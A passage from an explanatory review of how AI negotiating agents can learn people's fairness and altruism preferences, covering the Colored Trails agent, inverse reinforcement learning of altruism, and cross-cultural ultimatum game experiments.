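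Predictions based on the Zurich types were also wrong in ways that matter for bargaining. People averse to being behind were predicted never to repay trust, but when repaying cost them little, they did so about as often as moderate altruists. Both altruistic types also punished unkind choices, which the model predicts they would never do. The estimated delta is too small to produce punishment. A strong altruist who is behind and has been treated unkindly still gives the other player's payoff a weight of about 0.11, so hurting him would make her worse off. The model treats all unkind choices alike, but Bruhin and colleagues suspect that unkindness matters more when it is blatant, as when someone takes 900 and leaves her 300 although each could have had 600.

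A lowball ultimatum offer is blatant in this way. Yet by the threshold formula, the Zurich estimates imply that only about one person in eight would refuse 20 per cent of the sum, whereas 69 per cent of the Royal Holloway participants refused £4 out of £20. These were different people in a different country, but a gap this large suggests that even 117 choices of the wrong kind would not prepare an agent for Ben's refusals.

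### Why one study looks so much more hopeful

The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In both the trust games and the reward and punishment games, the participant moves last, so she knows what the other player has done. The same is true of the second move in the prisoner's dilemma, the one Royal Holloway test in which beta helped predict individuals' choices. Beta was a poor predictor of offers and contributions. People make those choices before they know what the other player will do, and hopes, fears and attitudes to risk can override a concern for equality. However, even people whose best choice under the model didn't depend on their expectations often chose something else.

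The number of choices also matters. With 117 choices, one slip hardly changes a person's type, while at Royal Holloway one slip near the switching point directly changed a participant's estimated alpha or beta. Sorting people into types reduces error further, because each type's parameters average out the errors of dozens of people. That is probably why the individual estimates added so little in Zurich. But if refusing low offers and contributing to the pot have different causes, more choices of the same kind would not have raised the near-zero correlation between them.

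### How many choices, and which ones

Suppose an agent takes the February types as its prior and knows how reliably each type chooses. It sees Ana, who is ahead, give up 100 points so that someone else gains 250. Under the logit rule, a strong altruist does this 75 per cent of the time and a moderate altruist 15 per cent. One such gift raises the probability that Ana is a strong altruist from 41 to 76 per cent, and a second raises it to 93 per cent. The agent can therefore learn from two well-chosen decisions much of what it would learn from 117, provided that the types are right and her errors are independent.

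If Ana had kept the money, the agent would have learned almost nothing about whether she minds being behind, because the probability of the third type would have risen only from 12 to 16 per cent. To identify people of this type, the agent needs to see choices they make when they are behind. If someone gives up 60 points to take 300 from a player who is ahead, the probability of the third type rises to 42 per cent. A second such choice raises it to 78 per cent and a third to 94. The agent needs more evidence to identify a rare type, and for this one the evidence must also be recent. On the Zurich figures, an agent that was certain in February should have been only 47 per cent sure by May.

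To predict refusals, the agent should look at offers that Ben could refuse. If he had an exact threshold between nothing and half of £20, four questions that each halved the remaining range would locate it to the nearest pound. But real people are less consistent, as the eleven participants without a clear switching point showed, so the agent should repeat the offers near the threshold. It should also ask before a bonus is at stake, because in a real negotiation it can only ask by making an offer, and one refusal ends the deal.

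## An agent that learned social preferences from trades in the game Colored Trails

An agent often meets Ben only once, over the bonus, and can't question him in advance or consult a record of his earlier choices, so it has to predict his answer from what other people have done. *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004) describes an early agent that did this. It learned which offers people accept from 192 games between strangers, then made offers to people it had never met. Its methods are simple by current standards, but the work included every step from recording people's choices to using what the agent learned to earn points.

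### The game

*The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) introduced Colored Trails, a game for people, computer programs or a mixture of both. In the version that Gal and colleagues used, two players start at random places on a board of 16 squares in four colours, and one square is the goal. Each player has four coloured chips and must hand in a chip of the matching colour to move onto a neighbouring square. She scores 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip she has left, and loses 10 for each square that still separates her from the goal.

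Players get their chips at random, so they often lack a colour they need. Suppose a player is three squares from the goal and has no chip for the first move. Without a trade, she scores 20 − 30, or −10. If she swaps a spare chip for the missing one and can then reach the goal, she finishes with one chip and scores 105. A chip worth 5 points to one player can be worth more than 100 to the other.

One player, the proposer, may suggest one exchange of chips, which the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, or the proposer makes no offer, both players continue with the chips they have. Gal and colleagues used only boards where a trade could get at least one player to the goal and where the two players could not both reach it without trading.

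This is close to an ultimatum game, except that after a refusal each player keeps a no-deal score, and one player's may be far higher than the other's. A good trade also increases the players' combined score, so there is no fixed sum to halve. A fair trade could be one that gives both players the same final score or one that raises both scores by the same amount, and on most boards these are different trades.

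### Four features of an offer

The agent described each offer with four numbers, all from the responder's point of view. The letter s stands for a player's score if the responder accepts, g for that player's gain over the no-deal score, R for the responder, and P for the proposer.

Individual benefit = g_R

Aggregate utility = g_R + g_P

Advantage of outcome = s_R − s_P

Advantage of trade = g_R − g_P

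In one game, the proposer would have scored 75 without a deal and the responder 150. Different proposers made three different offers on this board:

| Offer (proposer/responder) | Individual benefit | Aggregate utility | Advantage of outcome | Advantage of trade | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170/170 | 20 | 115 | 0 | −75 | Accepted |
| 180/155 | 5 | 110 | −25 | −100 | Refused |
| 150/190 | 40 | 115 | 40 | −35 | Accepted |

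(The scoring must have differed from the published rules, under which even a player holding all eight chips could score at most 135. Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, also give the refused offer as 180/160, which would change its features to 10, 115, −20 and −95.)

Gal and colleagues take the refusal of 180/155 as a sign that responders cared about equal outcomes. That may be right, but the refused offer was worse than 170/170 on all four features, so comparing the two can't show which features mattered. Selfishness alone can't explain the refusal, because accepting would have earned the responder 5 points. But participants earned one cent per point, so she lost only five cents by refusing and might simply have made a mistake.

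Inequality aversion could also explain the refusal, though not quite as it does in the bonus example. If this responder refuses, she stays 75 points ahead, and if she accepts, she ends up 25 points behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she refuses if her alpha is above 0.2 + 3 · beta. If she doesn't mind being ahead, her beta is 0 and any alpha above 0.2 is enough. With a beta of 0.33, close to the average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, she would need an alpha of about 1.2.

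### Learning from 192 responses

The agent assumed that a responder's utility from accepting is a weighted sum of the four features, and that refusing has a utility of zero. The logit choice rule turns this utility into P(accept | offer, t), the chance that a responder of type t accepts the offer. The rule needs no separate lambda here, because multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect as multiplying lambda by ten.

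Fitting separate weights for each person would require many choices from each and would not help with strangers. Gal and colleagues therefore used a mixture model, as Bruhin and colleagues later did in Zurich. Gal's data came from 32 people in two groups of 16. Each person played 12 games, some as proposer and some as responder, and never met the same partner twice in the same role.

To estimate a type's weights, the program needs to know which responses came from that type, but to work that out it needs the weights. It gets around this by starting with guesses for the weights and for each type's share of the population, and then improving them in turns:

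1. For each response, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each type produced it, with the types' current shares as the prior.
2. It sets each type's new share to the average of these probabilities over all the responses.
3. It adjusts each type's weights to make the observed responses more likely. A response counts more towards a type's weights the more probable it is that the type produced it.
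4. It repeats the process until its predictions for games it has set aside stop improving, which took about 20 passes.

The standard rule for the third step is

w_j ← w_j + rate · Σ P(t | response) · x_j · (y − P(accept | offer, t))

Here w_j is the type's weight on feature j, x_j is that feature's value, y is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal, and the sum runs over all responses.

For example, suppose 40 per cent of people are type A and 60 per cent are type B, and that A would accept an offer 20 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent. If the responder refuses, the probability that she is type A rises to 0.4 · 0.8 / (0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.3), or 64 per cent. The last bracket in the rule, the prediction error, is −0.2 for type A and −0.7 for type B. Multiplying each error by the updated probability of its type gives −0.13 and −0.25. The refusal therefore changes B's weights more, even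 though it probably came from an A, because the prediction for B was further off.

The published rule has a mistake. In place of the last bracket, it has 1 minus the probability of the response that occurred, which is correct for acceptances but needs a minus sign for refusals. As written, the rule would raise the program's estimate of how likely people are to accept the kind of offer they had just refused. The 2010 paper repeats the formula, but the program itself presumably used the right sign, because otherwise it would hardly have learned to make acceptable offers.

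Gal and colleagues fitted models with one, two and three types. The third type got a tiny share, so they used the two-type model.

| Type | Share | Individual benefit | Aggregate utility | Advantage of outcome | Advantage of trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to finish ahead | 36% | 3.00 | 5.13 | 4.61 | 0.46 |
| Wants to gain more | 63% | 3.13 | 4.95 | 0.47 | 3.30 |

They call both types partly altruistic, because both give a high weight to aggregate utility, but also competitive. One type competes over final scores and the other over gains.

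The responses can't really support such descriptions. Individual benefit is always half the sum of aggregate utility and advantage of trade. For the offer of 170/170, for example, it is (115 − 75)/2 = 20. Adding 2 to the weight on individual benefit and subtracting 1 from the weights on aggregate utility and advantage of trade therefore leaves the utility of every offer unchanged. On the original point scale, the second type's weights could just as well be 9.73, 1.65, 0.47 and 0, which describe somebody who cares mainly about her own gain and doesn't compare it with the proposer's.

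This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data cannot single out one explanation. The program rescaled each feature to run from −1 to 1 before learning, but the three weights then differ in their effects only through a constant that the rescaling creates, which has nothing to do with anyone's motives. The published descriptions of the weights vary accordingly. In 2004, Gal and colleagues said the weights of their one-type model described a highly competitive person who would hurt the other player to do better. In 2010, they said the same weights described someone who cares about both players' outcomes but also likes to do better than the proposer.

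None of this affects which offer the agent chooses, because equivalent weights give the same chance of acceptance. It would matter if the agent had to tell Ana why Ben refused.

### The test against people and two Nash strategies

To choose an offer, the agent went through the possible exchanges, of which there were at most 256. For each one it calculated the proposer's expected score,

Σ P(t) · [P(accept | offer, t) · s_P + (1 − P(accept | offer, t)) · n_P]

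where n_P is the proposer's no-deal score, and it offered the exchange with the highest result.

Gal and colleagues compared the agent with two programs that followed standard game theory. One used a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The version they used also rules out threats that a selfish player would not carry out, such as refusing a profitable trade, so the program offered the trade that was best for itself among those that left the responder no worse off. The other program used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the trade with the largest product of the two players' gains, g_P · g_R. It made no offer if no trade benefited both players.

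On the 75/150 board, the equilibrium program offered 180/155, which gives a product of gains of 105 · 5 = 525. The bargaining program offered 150/190, with a product of 3,000. The learning agent and the human proposer both offered 170/170. Asking for 180 instead of 170 raises the proposer's gain from 95 to 105, so it is worthwhile only if the responder is more than about 90 per cent as likely to accept. The learning agent could make this comparison, but the two Nash programs did not account for responders rejecting profitable trades.

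Ten new people took part in the test, in two groups of five. In each of the 21 rounds, one person and the three programs each made an offer on the same board, and each of the other four people responded to one offer.

| Proposer | Total points | Points per game | Accepted | Refused | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 2,880 | 137 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 116 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
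| Nash bargaining | 2,400 | 114 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2,100 | 100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The agent's lead over the equilibrium program was significant at the 5 per cent level, and the 2010 paper reports the same for its lead over Nash bargaining. The evidence that it beat the human proposers is weak, because its lead over them was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which most researchers would not count as significant.

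The learning agent earned more than human proposers because its accepted trades left it with higher scores. Responders turned down five of its 21 offers and only one of the 17 that people made, so each had 16 accepted. Human proposers may also have deliberately given up points to make the trade fair. The agent modelled the responder's social preferences but had none of its own, and it would have ignored Ana's too if she had sent it to negotiate for her.

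### Asking for a favour

In one game, the agent would have scored 45 without a deal and the responder 170. The agent proposed a trade that raised its own score to 70 and lowered hers to 150, and she accepted. Neither Nash program would ever make this offer, because it leaves the responder worse off. The agent made requests like this four times in the test, always to a responder who was much better off, and the responder agreed every time. The training data contained only one example of a responder agreeing to such a trade.

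Gal and colleagues attribute these acceptances to altruism. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player would give up 20 points so that a poorer player gains 25 only if their beta is at least 0.44, and 40 per cent of people in the model's distribution have a beta that high. If all four requests had similar terms, the chance of four acceptances in a row would be less than 3 per cent. These participants may have been unusually generous, or the game may have made them more generous.

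The learned model, however, predicts a yes for a different reason. The trade's four features are −20, 5, 80 and −45. The large positive one, advantage of outcome, is the 80 points by which the responder still leads after the trade, and it ignores the 125 by which she would lead if she refused. The learned model therefore predicts a yes because she finishes ahead, while Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts one because her lead shrinks. The two explanations would lead to different predictions if the agent proposed a trade that widened a rich responder's lead.

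The agent lost nothing by asking, since a refusal left it with its no-deal score, which helps explain why it made an offer in every game. If each of the four favours was worth 25 points, together they account for about 100 of the 440 points by which the agent beat the human proposers. A delegate that dealt with Ben every month might lose something by making such requests, and one that looked only for people likely to say yes could exploit generous people.

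### Limits of the test and later work

With ten people in the test, a few generous or stubborn responders could have changed the ranking. The 192 training responses came from only 32 people, about six each, so they were less informative than responses from 192 different people would have been. The learning procedure treated each response as coming from a new person, so it could assign one participant's choices to different types. The shares of 36 and 63 per cent could therefore mean that there are two kinds of people, or that most people respond one way on some boards and another way on others. Gal and colleagues led participants to believe that every opponent was human, so the results don't show how people would respond to an agent they knew to be an AI.

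In *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation* (2007), Gal and Pfeffer dealt with the repeated choices by assigning all of a person's choices in a series of games to one type. Ten people played 287 games in series of four to ten rounds, swapping roles each round. Responders who had received a good offer tended to make a good one in the next round. A model with weights from one-shot games fitted this behaviour worse than every model trained on the repeated games. The best models included either rewards for past kindness or a choice's expected effect on later rounds.

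The one-shot model's weights failed mainly at predicting offers. Of the offers people made, 42 per cent were among the quarter that the one-shot model rated most likely, compared with 51 per cent for the best model. The one-shot model predicted acceptances and refusals correctly 68 per cent of the time, close to the best model's 72 per cent. An agent could therefore start a longer relationship with what it had learned from single encounters, as long as it used that mainly to predict whether Ben would accept or refuse an offer.

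The 2010 paper describes a successor for repeated games in which players could break their agreements. This agent tracked how helpful and reliable each person had been and adjusted its offers accordingly, using weights the researchers set by hand. It averaged 143 points against students, who averaged 136 against each other. That difference could be due to chance, but the agent did clearly better when both players needed each other's chips, with 163 points to 131.

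Other researchers built fairness into their agents without learning it from anyone. In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) gave every agent an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3, and the agents bargained only with each other. In the ultimatum game they learned to offer about 28 per cent, close to the 27 per cent minimum that a responder with this alpha would accept. Responders drawn from Fehr and Schmidt's four types would reject the same offer 40 per cent of the time. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in a version of Colored Trails. Each model played against a copy of itself, so the results show how the models bargain, not what people consider fair.

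The way choices are presented also influences how generous people are. Gal and colleagues had 16 people play a set of Colored Trails games and gave another 16 the same choices as a table of payoffs. Proposers who used the game board offered responders an average gain of 48 points and kept 82 for themselves, while those who used the table offered 36 and kept 98. Participants made the equilibrium offer 57 times with the table and 13 times with the board.

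Gal and colleagues suspected that people might be more generous on the board because they couldn't see the payoffs, so they ran another version of the board game that displayed them. They report no significant difference from the original, although the statistic they print (t = 2.34 with 29 degrees of freedom) would normally count as significant. Whatever the cause, an agent that learned people's usual offers from payoff tables would expect harder bargaining than it would meet on the board, even though the trades were worth the same in both.

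## Inferring fairness from behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

The Colored Trails agent only had to predict which offers people would accept, so it didn't matter that its weights were consistent with several motives. A delegate meant to respect Ana's sense of fairness needs to know her motives, and they are often hard to infer from bargaining. If she offers Ben half of the bonus, she may think half is fair, or she may be afraid that he would refuse a smaller share. If Ben refuses $300, he may find it unfair, or he may hope that refusing will get him $400 next time.

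### Separating preferences from strategy

The dictator game separates Ana's two motives, because Ben can't refuse. Suppose Ana is selfish but believes Ben would refuse anything below 45 per cent. She offers him $450 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. If her beta is 0.6 instead, she gives half in both. Since small design details affect how much people give in the dictator game, the agent should keep the sum, the wording and the partner the same in both games.

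Ben makes no decision in the dictator game, so it can't explain his refusal. The agent would need to convince him that the offer is final and that they won't meet again. If he still refuses, he can't be holding out for better terms.

Ana is unlikely to play a dictator game in the middle of a negotiation. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, tried to separate the motives using bargaining alone. In their version of Colored Trails, the responder might also have an offer from a third player, which the proposer couldn't see. The model gives each proposer one set of weights for her own preferences and another for what she believes about the responder:

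P(accept) = exp(V) / (exp(V) + 1 + exp(z))

Expected utility = U · P(accept)

U is the offer's value to the proposer, which depends on both players' gains. V is her estimate of the offer's value to the responder, and z is her estimate of the unseen offer's value to him. She chooses among all possible offers by the logit rule.

When an offer is so good that the responder is certain to accept it, P(accept) is 1 and only U affects the proposer's choice, as in a dictator game. Her beliefs about what he will accept can then be inferred from how quickly she becomes less likely to make offers as they get worse for him. Ficici and Pfeffer use this to prove that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour over all possible offers. But the proof relies on extremely attractive offers, and a real game contains few of them.

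The model was fitted to 536 proposals by 69 people. Random guessing assigned a typical probability of 0.7 per cent to the offers people made, because there could be as many as 400 to choose from. A version in which proposers think responders share their own preferences raised this to 1.1 per cent, but a version that left out proposers' beliefs raised it to 1.2 per cent. Giving proposers correct beliefs raised it to 1.68 per cent, and letting the program estimate their beliefs raised it only slightly more, to 1.71 per cent.

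Most proposers seem to have judged responders fairly well. In one typical run of the program, about three quarters of proposers acted as if half of responders were the harder-to-please type, when only a third were. Proposers with that belief would make generous offers even if they were not generous, but the evidence for mistaken beliefs is weak (p = 0.07). Ficici and Pfeffer point out that a proposer may also make generous offers because she dislikes risk. Their model leaves this out, so it could misclassify a cautious, selfish person as a kind one.

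### Rewards for oneself and for others

In Colored Trails, the researchers knew how many points each outcome was worth. An agent watching people at work may see only their actions, and has to infer both what they want and how much they care about each other. Inferring what an agent wants from its actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies it to Markov games, in which all the players act at each of many steps and their actions change the situation they face next.

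In a group of n agents, agent i's reward at each step is

R_i = r_i + (lambda_i / (n − 1)) · Σ r_k

where the sum runs over the other agents. The intrinsic reward r_i is what the agent wants for itself, and lambda_i is its altruism, which has nothing to do with the lambda in the logit rule. An agent with a lambda of 0 is selfish. At 1 it values the others' average reward as much as its own, and at −1 it would give up one unit of its own reward to reduce their average by one.

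The same behaviour can often come from different combinations of r and lambda. Suppose Ana and Ben work in a kitchen. Ana can cook or stand idle, and Ben gets a reward of 1 for delivering each soup she cooks. From how often she cooks, the agent calculates that cooking is worth 0.4 more to her than standing idle. If r is what she gets from cooking itself, then

r + lambda · 1 = 0.4

Ana would cook equally often in any of these three cases: she enjoys cooking and does not care about Ben (r = 0.4, lambda = 0), she gets nothing from cooking and does it for him (r = 0, lambda = 0.4), or she loves cooking and dislikes him (r = 0.8, lambda = −0.4).

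### Why it helps to change partners

Now suppose Ana works a shift with Carla, who gets a reward of only 0.25 from a delivery, and cooking is worth 0.1 more to Ana than standing idle. This gives a second equation, r + 0.25 · lambda = 0.1. The only solution to both equations is r = 0 and lambda = 0.4, so Ana was cooking for Ben's sake. The agent must also learn what deliveries are worth to Ben and Carla, so it needs to see each of them work with more than one partner too.

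Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this result. If the agent sees each person in two different groups, it can recover each lambda exactly and each r up to a constant. Adding one person, Carla, is enough, because the pairs Ana and Ben, Ben and Carla, and Ana and Carla include each person twice. Ana's partners must also behave differently enough to change the consequences of her actions. If Ben and Carla behaved identically, seeing Ana with Carla would reveal nothing new about Ana. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice.

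The example also relied on Ana's choices being noisy. A perfectly rational Ana would cook every time, whether cooking was worth 0.4 or 4 more to her, so her choices would show which option she preferred but not by how much. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) makes the same point about games, where a single Nash equilibrium can fit many different sets of rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player follows the logit rule given how the others behave. How often a player chooses each action then shows how much she prefers it.

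Both papers also state that any set of rewards has only one such noisy equilibrium, whereas it may have several Nash equilibria. This holds only if there is enough noise, which makes each player respond less sharply to the others, so that their adjustments can settle at only one point. Suppose two cooks each get a reward of 1 if they pick the same side of the kitchen and nothing otherwise. If the reliability parameter in the logit rule is 1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. If it is 4, which means less noise, there are also equilibria in which both go left 98 per cent of the time or both go right 98 per cent of the time. These extra equilibria don't undermine the proof about changing partners, which starts from observed behaviour, but a program that predicts behaviour from rewards could predict the wrong equilibrium.

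### Two Bayesian methods

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two ways to estimate r and lambda. The direct method works like this:

1. The program guesses every agent's rewards and altruism, starting from its prior.
2. For each group, it draws a value for the agents' reliability and computes the equilibrium that the guesses imply.
3. It calculates how probable the observed actions are in that equilibrium.
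4. It changes the guesses to make those actions more probable, without straying too far from the prior, and adds a little random noise.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, discards the early guesses and keeps the rest as its posterior.

The noise stops the program from settling on a single best answer, so the guesses it keeps show how uncertain it is.

Computing an equilibrium at every pass is slow. The policy-oriented method avoids this by describing the behaviour before explaining it:

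1. For each group, the program estimates how often each agent takes each action in each situation, and keeps many plausible versions of these frequencies.
2. It guesses the agents' rewards and altruism.
3. It picks one version of the frequencies and measures how far they are from what the logit rule would prescribe under those guesses, given what the other agents were doing.
4. It treats guesses with a smaller gap as more plausible, with a probability proportional to exp(−c · gap) times the prior. It adjusts them accordingly and adds noise.
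5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, and again keeps the later guesses.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried a different gap, the most that any agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone. As they point out, the policy-oriented method does not assume that people play an equilibrium, but with the gap in step 3 it still favours rewards that make people look like logit choosers. They say it is unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality.

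### Tests on simulated agents

None of the demonstrators was human. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave simulated agents rewards and altruism levels, computed their equilibrium and recorded what they did. This let them compare the estimates with the true values, but it also meant that the agents behaved exactly as the direct method assumes. (A later section covers Oliveira et al. (2025), who study how AI could learn altruism from human cultural groups.)

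The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents took turns playing in groups of three, and each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. The table gives the error in estimated altruism, on a scale where 1 is as bad as random guessing. MAMQL and MAAIRL are earlier methods that Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to estimate altruism from only one group.

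| Method | Error with four groups | Error with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, logit gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Policy-oriented, gain from changing behaviour | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

Changing partners made a large difference to the policy-oriented method but little difference to the direct method, which did well even with one group. The direct method may have needed extra partners less because it used the correct model of behaviour and the correct range for rewards, 0 to 1. It was less reliable in four-player games, where its accuracy fell with more data. It was also slow, taking 6,200 seconds with four groups, compared with 384 for the policy-oriented method.

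These errors look small partly because the simulated agents' altruism ranged so widely, from −5 to 5. If random guessing means drawing a number from that range, an error of 0.024 corresponds to missing the true value by about 0.6. The strong and moderate altruists in Zurich differed in lambda by only about 0.7 when they were ahead, so an error of 0.6 could easily make one type look like the other.

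The second test was a cooking game with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with lambdas between −0.25 and 0. After learning the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings, the program replaced one chef with an AI partner whose level of altruism the researchers could choose.

When the program had seen all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards (an error of 0.025). The error was 0.330 when the program had seen only one pair, and 0.450 for MAMQL. Making the MAMQL partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was wrong about what the chef wanted. Ana's delegate could make the same mistake if it tried to help Ben but assumed he cared only about money, when he would rather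 have a credit on the project.

People would be harder to learn from than these agents. The agents' recordings contained a million steps (1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each), while the Zurich students made 117 choices each. In further simulations, the methods struggled when agents were very erratic or almost perfectly consistent, and the estimates of altruism depended more on the program's settings than the estimates of intrinsic rewards did.

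The model also makes assumptions that people often violate. It assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which two strangers don't. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) drop this assumption in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* and let team members work out each other's goals as they go. The model also gives each agent the same altruism towards everyone, but the strong altruists in Zurich gave up more for people who had been kind to them. Finally, it assumes that everybody's choices are equally reliable. If Ben's were half as reliable as Ana's, his rewards would appear half their true size, and her altruism towards him would appear twice its true size.

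### Equality or a larger total

An early version of the paper called lambda "fairness", but "altruism" is a better name because lambda measures how much someone cares about the others' total, not how evenly it is shared. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise uses the term "efficiency concerns" for a linear preference of this kind and treats Fehr and Schmidt's model separately.

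Suppose Ana can divide $1,000 among herself, Ben and Carla in one of two ways, and each person's own reward is the money they get. She keeps $300 either way, and can give Ben and Carla $350 each or give Ben $700 and Carla nothing. Her total reward is 300 + (lambda/2) · 700 in both cases, so the model predicts that she is equally likely to choose either division, whatever her lambda is, though anyone who cares about equality would choose the first.

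With only two people, the model can misinterpret a wish for equality as hostility. The table shows what three kinds of people would choose. The one who wants equality has an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.6, and the one who wants a larger total has a lambda of 0.5.

| Options (Ana/Ben) | Selfish | Wants equality | Wants a larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700/$100 or $600/$500 | $700/$100 | $600/$500 | $600/$500 |
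| $500/$500 or $500/$700 | Either | $500/$500 | $500/$700 |

If Ana gives up $100 in the first choice, the model implies that her lambda is at least 0.25 and predicts that she will let Ben have $700 in the second. But if she wants equality, she will choose $500 each instead, which only a negative lambda can explain. An agent that fitted one lambda to both choices might conclude that she is selfish and inconsistent.

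The model can avoid this contradiction, but only by counting Ana's fairness preference as part of her intrinsic reward, r. An agent's intrinsic reward may depend on the whole state of the game, which can include what everyone has earned. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards in similar games, notes that such a reward can reflect interactions among agents as well as individual preferences. Ana's dislike of unequal outcomes could therefore be included in r, as if it were something she wanted for herself, and lambda would not reflect it.

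*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) bases its agents' utility on the logarithms of payoffs. Adding up logarithms favours giving Ben and Carla $350 each over giving one of them $700 and the other nothing, but it also favours giving them $500 and $700 over giving them $500 each. It therefore can't describe someone who would choose $500 each to avoid the gap, despite the smaller total.

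To capture that, the weight on the other person's payoff has to depend on who is ahead, as it does with alpha and beta. Someone who wants a larger total gives the other person's payoff a positive weight in both cases. Someone who wants equality gives it a positive weight when she is ahead and a negative one when she is behind. In a game with many steps, the model should compare what people have earned over time, because two chefs may be doing equally well even if they are paid at different moments. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives a reward of this kind:

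R_i = r_i − (alpha / (n − 1)) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − (beta / (n − 1)) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here, e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The paper uses this formula to train agents, not to infer what people want. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers separate weights for material outcomes and payoff inequality from play in three games, but the players are language models. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) presents a Bayesian model of how to learn other people's values, with separate terms for the total payoff, the lowest payoff and departures from equality.

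### Choosing what to observe

Even with the right terms in its model, an agent can't tell two motives apart if it sees only choices where both lead to the same action. Suppose it thinks Ana is equally likely to want equality or a larger total, and that a person with either motive makes the choice the table shows for that motive nine times out of ten. If she gives up $100 so that Ben gets $500 instead of $100, the probability that she wants equality stays at 50 per cent, even if she does this a hundred times. If she then chooses $500 each over $500 for herself and $700 for Ben, the probability rises to 90 per cent.

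The same reasoning applies to partners. The agent learned from seeing Ana work with Carla because Carla cared less than Ben about deliveries, and it would have learned little from a partner with Ben's tastes and habits. Villin and Dimitrakakis's programs use whatever groups they are given, and the published version (2026) leaves choosing informative groups to future work. A delegate could start with simpler choices, such as asking Ana how she would divide a bonus if Ben had no power to refuse.

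## Ultimatum games in small-scale societies

Most of the people whose choices the agent has learned from so far were students in rich countries. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo had played the ultimatum game in much the same way, so relying on students seemed harmless in the early 1990s. But in 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reported that the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, offered an average of 26 per cent of the sum. They refused only one of 21 offers, although more than three quarters were below 30 per cent. Graduate students in Los Angeles offered an average of 48 per cent under the same protocol.

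To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, Henrich and other field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published the first results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) and the full report in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005).

### How the researchers ran the games

The 15 societies included foragers, slash-and-burn farmers, nomadic herders and settled farmers. In all, 564 pairs played the ultimatum game once, and players did not learn who their partners were. The stake was one day's local wage in most places, but three days' wages among the Hadza of Tanzania, eight days' among two groups of Mongolian herders and ten days' in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community.

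The researchers tested whether people understood the game and excluded those who didn't, but they explained it in different ways. Some taught a whole group at once and others went from house to house. Most avoided comparing the game to anything in daily life, but the experimenter among the Aché of Paraguay compared it to how the Aché share the fat of animals they hunt. In Ecuador, the experimenter brought the Achuar and Quichua together by calling a *minga*, normally a day of communal work. In Lamalera, players divided packs of cigarettes so that the game wouldn't look like gambling, and responders answered offers that the researcher had made up.

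*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) and *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) report the results of a second round of experiments, which used a more uniform procedure. The team returned to five of its earlier populations and added ten new ones. The stake was one day's wage everywhere, and participants received a fifth of a day's wage for turning up. Each person heard a fixed script in a local language, had to answer two test questions in a row correctly, and could not discuss the game while waiting.

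The most useful change for an agent was that responders now said in advance whether they would accept each possible share, in steps of 10 per cent. In the first round they had answered only the offer they received, so a group that received generous offers gave little evidence of which low offers it would refuse. The Aché refused none of their 51 offers, but only two were for 20 per cent or less. The Tsimane of Bolivia refused none of 70, including five that low. Even if 45 per cent of Tsimane would refuse such an offer, all five would be accepted by chance about one time in twenty.

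The second round also included a third-party punishment game. The proposer divides the stake with a second player, who has no say. A third player receives half the stake's value and can spend a fifth of that money to make the proposer lose three times as much. If the stake is $100, a proposer who gives away $10 keeps $90, but loses $30 of it if the third player pays $10 to punish her.

### Offers and refusals

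The figures below are from the 2005 report.

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (made up) | 3 of 8 (made up) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
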